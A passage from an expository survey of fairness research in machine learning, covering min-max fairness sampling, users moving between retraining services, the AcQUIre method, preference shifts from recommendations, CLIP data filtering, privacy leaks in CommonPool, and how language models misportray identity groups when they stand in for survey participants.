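*ICON²* (2023), a follow-up that Hoffman co-authored, addresses how to separate skin tone from other things that make a scene difficult. Samples have also grown. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities and found biases against people with parallel legs, straight elbows or a side-on position, which is how a person crossing the road often appears. They could work at this scale because they computed posture automatically from existing annotations of people's joints. They didn't test skin tone, which would have needed new labels.

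### Improving the worst-served group

Wilson and colleagues chose their training weights by hand. In a method first posted in 2020 and published in 2022, the training procedure adjusts the emphasis itself. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, a team that included Morgenstern, aimed at min-max fairness, which means making the error of the worst-served group as small as possible. If θ stands for the model's parameters and Rᵢ(θ) for its risk in group i, the aim is to find the θ that minimises

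maxᵢ Rᵢ(θ).

In the earlier lending example, this favours the rule with error rates of 5% and 30% over the one with 4% and 38%, although the second has the lower average error. It also avoids "levelling down", whereas requiring equal error rates would favour a rule that errs for 32% of each group, which is worse for both groups than 5% and 30%.

The basic algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Measure the current model's loss for each group on a fixed comparison set.
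2. Draw a new example from the group with the highest loss.
3. Adjust the model slightly to reduce its loss on that example.

At the end, the algorithm returns the average of all the models along the way. To see why, suppose a model has to predict a single number for everyone. The right answer is 0 for 90% of people and 10 for the rest, and the loss is the squared error. Ordinary training settles on 1, with a loss of 1 for the larger group and 81 for the smaller. From there, the algorithm draws examples from the smaller group and raises its prediction. Once the prediction passes 5, the larger group has the higher loss, so the algorithm draws from that group and lowers it again. The prediction keeps moving around 5, and averaging smooths this out. Both groups then have a loss of 25. The smaller group's loss has fallen from 81, but the average loss has risen from 9.

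For convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global one, Abernethy and colleagues prove that after T steps the expected loss of the worst-served group is at most

minθ maxᵢ Rᵢ(θ) + WL/√T + 2Δ.

W is the greatest distance the parameters may have to move, L is an upper limit on how steep the loss can be, and Δ accounts for errors in measuring group losses on the comparison set. Taking four times as many steps halves the middle term but does not reduce Δ, which depends on the group with the fewest records. A second algorithm keeps a weight for every group and raises the weights of those with high losses. Its optimisation error shrinks like 1/T, but each step requires a pass through all the data, and the theorem covers only the loss on the training data.

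The convexity assumption holds for linear and logistic regression but generally not for neural networks, so a detector like those in the 2019 study would have no such guarantee.

The largest experiment used 101,766 hospital records of diabetes patients to predict who would be readmitted, with patients grouped by age. On patients held out from training, the method produced lower loss and error rates for the two oldest groups than ordinary training did. It also improved a small neural network's results for its worst-served group. On two datasets of under 2,000 records each, results improved for the worst-served group but typically worsened for the others. The results were similar to those of two existing min-max methods, which retrain the whole model in each round, whereas this one makes a single small adjustment.

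If one group is hard to predict, the algorithm may focus almost entirely on that group and neglect everyone else. Abernethy and colleagues suggest sampling from the whole population with probability p, and from the worst-served group otherwise. In the example above, optimising for the corresponding mixture with p = 0.8 gives a prediction of 2.8, with an average loss of about 12 overall and about 52 for the smaller group. The right p can't be determined mathematically, because it depends on how much the majority should give up.

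Another weakness of always sampling from the group that currently looks worst is that this impression may rest on little data. Shekhar and colleagues found in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) that purely greedy sampling can settle on the wrong mixture of groups, so some exploration is necessary. They also proved that an earlier version of Abernethy and colleagues' method, which did explore, can't be improved on in general. Their theory assumes that exactly one mixture equalises the groups' risks, which they acknowledge may not always be true. Abernethy and colleagues object that the assumptions behind it often fail in practice.

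The objection about measured merit also applies to min-max fairness, because it assumes that the labels are correct. Abernethy and colleagues give the example of arrest records, which are a poor measure of crime where policing is racially biased.

A user of the data is unlikely to notice such a problem without knowing where the labels came from. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Timnit Gebru, Morgenstern and five colleagues proposed that creators publish each dataset with a datasheet, a document explaining why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. According to the article, Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun to try out datasheets internally.

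## How users and data change in response to learning systems, from 2022 onward

Giving a badly served group extra weight in training can help only while its members keep using the service. When they leave, the service loses their data, a kind of endogenous distribution shift. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei, Morgenstern and colleagues (2022) examined the results of this shift when people can choose among several services.

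### Users who move and services that retrain

The model divides the population into groups, which can be as broad as an age group or as narrow as one person. Group i makes up a share βᵢ of the population and gives a share αᵢⱼ of its use to service j. Each service predicts with its own parameters θⱼ, and Rᵢ(θⱼ) is the risk that group i faces there. Two updates alternate:

1. Users shift towards the services that work better for them. In the paper's main example, the new αᵢⱼ is proportional to αᵢⱼ · e^(−γRᵢ(θⱼ)), where γ controls how fast people react.
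2. Each service adjusts its parameters to lower the average loss of the users it has now, without knowing which groups they belong to.

Suppose three equally large groups have ideal predictions of 0, 4 and 10. Call them the low, middle and high groups, and let the loss be the squared error. A single service does best on average by predicting 4.67. With two services, the process can end in two different ways:

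| Arrangement | Predictions | Low group's risk | Middle group's risk | High group's risk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One service | 4.67 | 21.8 | 0.4 | 28.4 | 16.9 |
| Low and middle share a service | 2 and 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Middle and high share a service | 0 and 7 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 6.0 |

A small initial difference is enough to separate the groups. Suppose services A and B each have half of the middle and high groups, but A has 60% of the low group. After training, A predicts 4.375 and B predicts 5. The low group's risk is 19.1 at A and 25 at B, so with γ = 0.1 its share at A rises to 73%, while the high group's share at B rises to 66%. When the services retrain, their predictions move apart to about 3.4 and 6.0, which gives both groups more reason to keep moving. The middle group also moves to A, but more slowly, and the average risk settles at 2.7.

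If the services instead start with predictions of 1 and 6, and each group goes straight to the service that is better for it, the middle group joins the high group. The services then retrain to 0 and 7. The middle group now has a risk of 9 and would have 16 at the other service, so it stays, and the average risk remains at 6.0.

### Why each group ends up with one service

Dean and colleagues analyse the process through the total risk,

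R_total = Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢ αᵢⱼ Rᵢ(θⱼ).

This sum never rises when users move to better services, because the models stay the same, or when services retrain, because the users stay where they are. An outcome can therefore be asymptotically stable, meaning that the system returns to it after any small disturbance, only if it is a local minimum of the sum.

To see where the low points are, put the low group at A and the high group at B, and let a share a of the middle group use A. If both services train fully on their users, the average risk is

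⅓ [16a/(1 + a) + 36(1 − a)/(2 − a)].

This is 6.0 when a = 0, rises to 6.2 at a = 0.2, and falls to 2.7 at a = 1. At a = 0.2, the middle group has a risk of 11.1 at either service, so nobody has a reason to switch. But if slightly more than a fifth of the group uses A, A's prediction moves towards the group's ideal and B's moves away from it, and the rest of the group switches to A. If slightly less than a fifth uses A, the predictions move the other way and the whole group ends up at B.

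The general proof works the same way. For any fixed set of models, the total risk is linear in the shares αᵢⱼ. If the best models are chosen for each allocation, the total risk is the minimum of many linear functions. It is therefore concave, meaning that its graph never falls below the straight line between any two of its points. Apart from flat stretches, its local minima are only at the corners of the region, where every share is 0 or 1 and each group uses a single service. A corner is asymptotically stable if every group strictly prefers its current service. This rules out pairing the low and high groups, because they would share a prediction of 5 and the low group would prefer the middle group's service, which predicts 4.

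As an exception, a group's members can split in any proportion between two services that are both already ideal for the group. According to the abstract, asymptotically stable outcomes are always segmented, but an example in the paper's appendix has a split outcome that is asymptotically stable because of how users there settle ties. This correction is minor, since an arbitrarily small change in the groups' losses can remove all such cases.

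### What more services do for users

Dean and colleagues define social welfare as a quantity that rises whenever total risk falls. Welfare therefore never declines during the process, and the stable outcomes are local maxima. Finding the best outcome overall is as hard as k-means clustering, which divides points among k centres so that the squared distances from points to their centres are as small as possible. No efficient general method is known for that problem, so short-sighted users and services are unlikely to always find the best outcome.

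The shortfall can be very large. In an example modelled on the paper's, two groups of 49% each have ideals of 0 and 1, and a third group of 2% has an ideal of 25. The best arrangement gives the third group its own service, for a total risk of about 0.25. In another stable outcome, the third group shares a service with the second. That service predicts about 1.9, so the third group's risk is over 500 and the total is about 11, or 45 times the optimum.

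Still, a choice of services can prevent a spiral that occurs with only one. If the high group in the first example leaves the only service, the service retrains on the remaining users and predicts 2, which would give the high group a risk of 64 if it returned. Hashimoto and colleagues had earlier described how minority groups can drop out of a system in this way. When there is a second service, the users who leave the first provide the second with data to train a model that suits them.

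The researchers also prove that if a service splits into two identical halves, the result is unstable unless the original model was already ideal for all its users. When it is unstable, a small disturbance leads to strictly lower total risk. In a simulation with 50 groups, they started with two services and repeatedly split one at random until there were as many services as groups. Total risk fell, but some groups had higher risk after a service was split. The same happens to the middle group in the table, whose risk rises from 0.4 with a single service, which happened to suit it almost perfectly, to 4 or 9 with two.

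Another simulation used 2018 census data on commuting times in California to calculate losses for six racial groups, which made up between 1.2% and 61% of the population. Each group started out split almost evenly among three services and again ended up with one. This doesn't show that commuters would behave that way, because the data determined only how well a model suited each group, and the groups moved between services according to the assumed rule. Dean and colleagues note that most people who stream music in China use Tencent and most in Mexico use Spotify, but they don't claim that retraining is the main reason.

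### How far the assumptions can stretch

Like the min-max guarantee, the theory assumes convex risks, so it doesn't generally cover neural networks. Without convexity, total risk still can't rise as long as each update lowers risk for whoever makes it. But a service might stop at a model that isn't the best for its current users, and the classification of stable outcomes would no longer follow.

The assumption that services are short-sighted matters more. In the better outcome in the table, the two services predict 2 and 10. If the second deliberately lowers its prediction to 5.9, the middle group's risk there is 3.6, compared with 4 at the first service, so that group switches. The high group stays because the first service is much worse for it. Once the first service has retrained on the low group alone and predicts 0, the second can raise its prediction to 7, which is now the best for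 its own users. It has doubled its market share, and the average risk has risen from 2.7 to 6.0. A company that plans ahead could therefore profit from moving the market to a worse stable outcome. The paper leaves such competition to future work.

Users in the model are also short-sighted and care only about accuracy. Some complications of real markets do little harm to the welfare result. If a fifth of a group never leaves one service and the rest respond to quality, total risk still can't rise, although the group never ends up entirely on one service. Prices and friends on the same platform are a bigger problem, because they can draw people to a service that works worse for them.

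Total risk has the same weakness as an average error rate, since a tiny group can have an arbitrarily high risk even when the total is as low as possible. It also leaves out any harm from separating groups. Dean and colleagues accept that in some settings this harm may outweigh the gain in accuracy.

### Leaving a service and gaming it

People can also respond to a system by changing their features to get a favorable decision, like the loan applicants who rearrange their accounts. Computer scientists call the problem of learning from such people strategic classification. It differs from participation dynamics, in which each group's data stays the same and only the mix of groups at each service changes.

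The two also differ in whether users and services want the same thing. A listener and a music service both benefit from accurate recommendations, so a single total can fall with every move. A loan applicant who is likely to default wants approval rather than an accurate prediction. Approval would help the applicant but hurt the lender, so the total need not fall with every move. Dean and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner that people who can choose between competing providers have no incentive to engage in such manipulation. The result is less reassuring for an applicant whom every lender has reason to reject.

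### Choosing where to start

Since the starting point can decide between an average risk of 2.7 and one of 6.0, a company launching several services has reason to choose it carefully. The difficulty is that it learns what users want only after it has something to offer them. Bose, Curmei and colleagues (2023), in *Initializing Services in Interactive ML Systems for Diverse Users*, again with Morgenstern, proposed a method called AcQUIre:

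1. Pick a user at random, learn that user's preferences and build the first service around them.
2. Let everyone use the best service available, and record each user's loss.
3. Pick another user, with probability proportional to that loss, and build the next service around them. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k services.

In the three-group example, if the first service predicts 0, the losses are 0, 16 and 100, so the second service has an 86% chance of going to the high group. Over all possible first picks, the method leads to the worse outcome about 15% of the time. Picking two different groups at random would do so a third of the time.

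Bose and colleagues prove that the expected total loss is at most K(2 + log k) times the lowest possible, where k is the number of services and K depends on how much users' loss functions differ. For k-means++, the clustering method that AcQUIre generalises, the factor is 8(2 + log k), or about 21.5 for two services. This bound is weak for a small market, but the factor grows slowly as services are added. The proof assumes that a service built around a user's preferences gives that user no loss. A fair version of AcQUIre gives members of small demographic groups a higher chance of selection and limits the average loss of the worst-served group, though its bound is larger by a factor equal to the number of groups.

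The researchers tested the method on commuting times in 7,025 zip-code areas and on film ratings, averaging results across 500 runs. Always picking the worst-served area worked well with fewer than ten services but did worse than random choice as the number grew. AcQUIre did best overall and kept its advantage after the services retrained.

### When recommendations change what people want

In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) assume that a user's tastes move towards content they like and away from content they dislike, whereas the work described so far treats people's ideals as fixed. With a step size of 0.1, a user whose affinity for an item starts at 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match, reaches about 0.97 after 20 recommendations of it. High ratings are therefore easy to get and are weak evidence that a recommender found what the user originally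 wanted. Users with different tastes can also converge on the same nearby item, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". They show that a suitable random mixture of items can keep tastes close to where they began, if the catalogue is varied enough and users become less impressionable over time. The model leaves out boredom, which makes users like an item less as they see more of it.

### Who remains in web-scraped data

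Developers' software can also remove groups from training data. Large image models learn from pictures and captions collected from the web, and developers discard most of these pairs as low quality. In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno, Morgenstern and colleagues examined one widely used filter. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and text as points in the same space, and keeps the 30% of pairs whose image and caption lie closest together. The researchers applied the filter to a sample of 12.8 million pairs from the DataComp CommonPool dataset and compared how often different kinds of data passed.

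Of the pairs Hong and colleagues checked for language, 35.5% had English captions. These passed the filter 48% of the time, so they would make up about 57% of the remaining pairs. This is unsurprising, since CLIP learned from English text. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than those naming other identities. Among about 11,000 images with a single face, commercial software labelled 42.1% more as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", in which groups that start with less data lose a larger share of it.

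The pattern doesn't always hold. Images that CLIP associated with White faces were 66.8% of those sorted by race, yet they passed less often than images associated with Black or Latino faces. All these labels come from software or keywords, not from the people shown. A low pass rate could also reflect poor captions on the websites where a group's pictures appear. The researchers didn't train models to measure how the filter affects accuracy, but the study does show that the filter changes who is in the data. Developers chose the cutoff for its effect on benchmark scores, which may not reveal this change.

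More representation in data isn't always in people's interest. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched for personal information in a random 0.1% of CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They used software to flag candidates, then checked them by eye, and found credit cards, passports, social security numbers and children's birth certificates. A keyword search for résumés produced 3,634 downloadable images. Of these, 805 showed legible documents that weren't obviously fake, and the researchers matched 168 to a real person's online presence by at least three details. Scaled up to the full dataset, that suggests between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. Even the upper figure could be too low, because keywords miss some résumés and some people have no public profile.

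CommonPool's download tool blurs faces by default, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it misses at least 100 million images of real faces. The dataset's creators had warned in its datasheet that sensitive data was "highly likely", so the kind of documentation Morgenstern had helped propose disclosed the problem but didn't prevent it. A dissatisfied user can leave a service, but someone whose old résumé is in a scraped dataset probably doesn't know it's there, and deleting the original doesn't remove copies on other sites.

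Some researchers and companies have begun using language models in place of survey participants. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whose views these models reproduce. Their paper, *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They recruited 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities in the United States and prompted four models to answer as members of those groups, with 100 responses per group and question. They also asked people to answer as members of groups they didn't belong to, so they could check whether the models' answers were closer to these outsiders' imitations than to what members wrote about themselves.

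The researchers asked the four models what it is like to have a given identity and made 24 comparisons per group, using six measures of similarity for each model. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The effect did not appear on more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic. Prompting with a name typical of Black Americans, instead of the label "Black", often brought answers closer to those of Black participants.

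The models' answers were also less varied than people's on almost every measure. When answers were sorted into five categories, 100 responses from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, made GPT-4 produce nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to training that rewards likely text, but this explanation is incomplete. If 70% of people answer one way and 30% another, a model minimises the standard training loss by giving those answers 70% and 30% of the time, rather than always giving the first. Later training to make models helpful and inoffensive may explain more of it, though responses also lacked variety in the one model of the four that had been trained on data with moralising answers removed. The researchers' explanation for why models express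 outsiders' views of a group is more convincing, since online text that names a group often comes from people outside it. They expected both problems to persist in newer models trained the same way, but they ran their tests in mid-2023, so their counts may not hold for current models.
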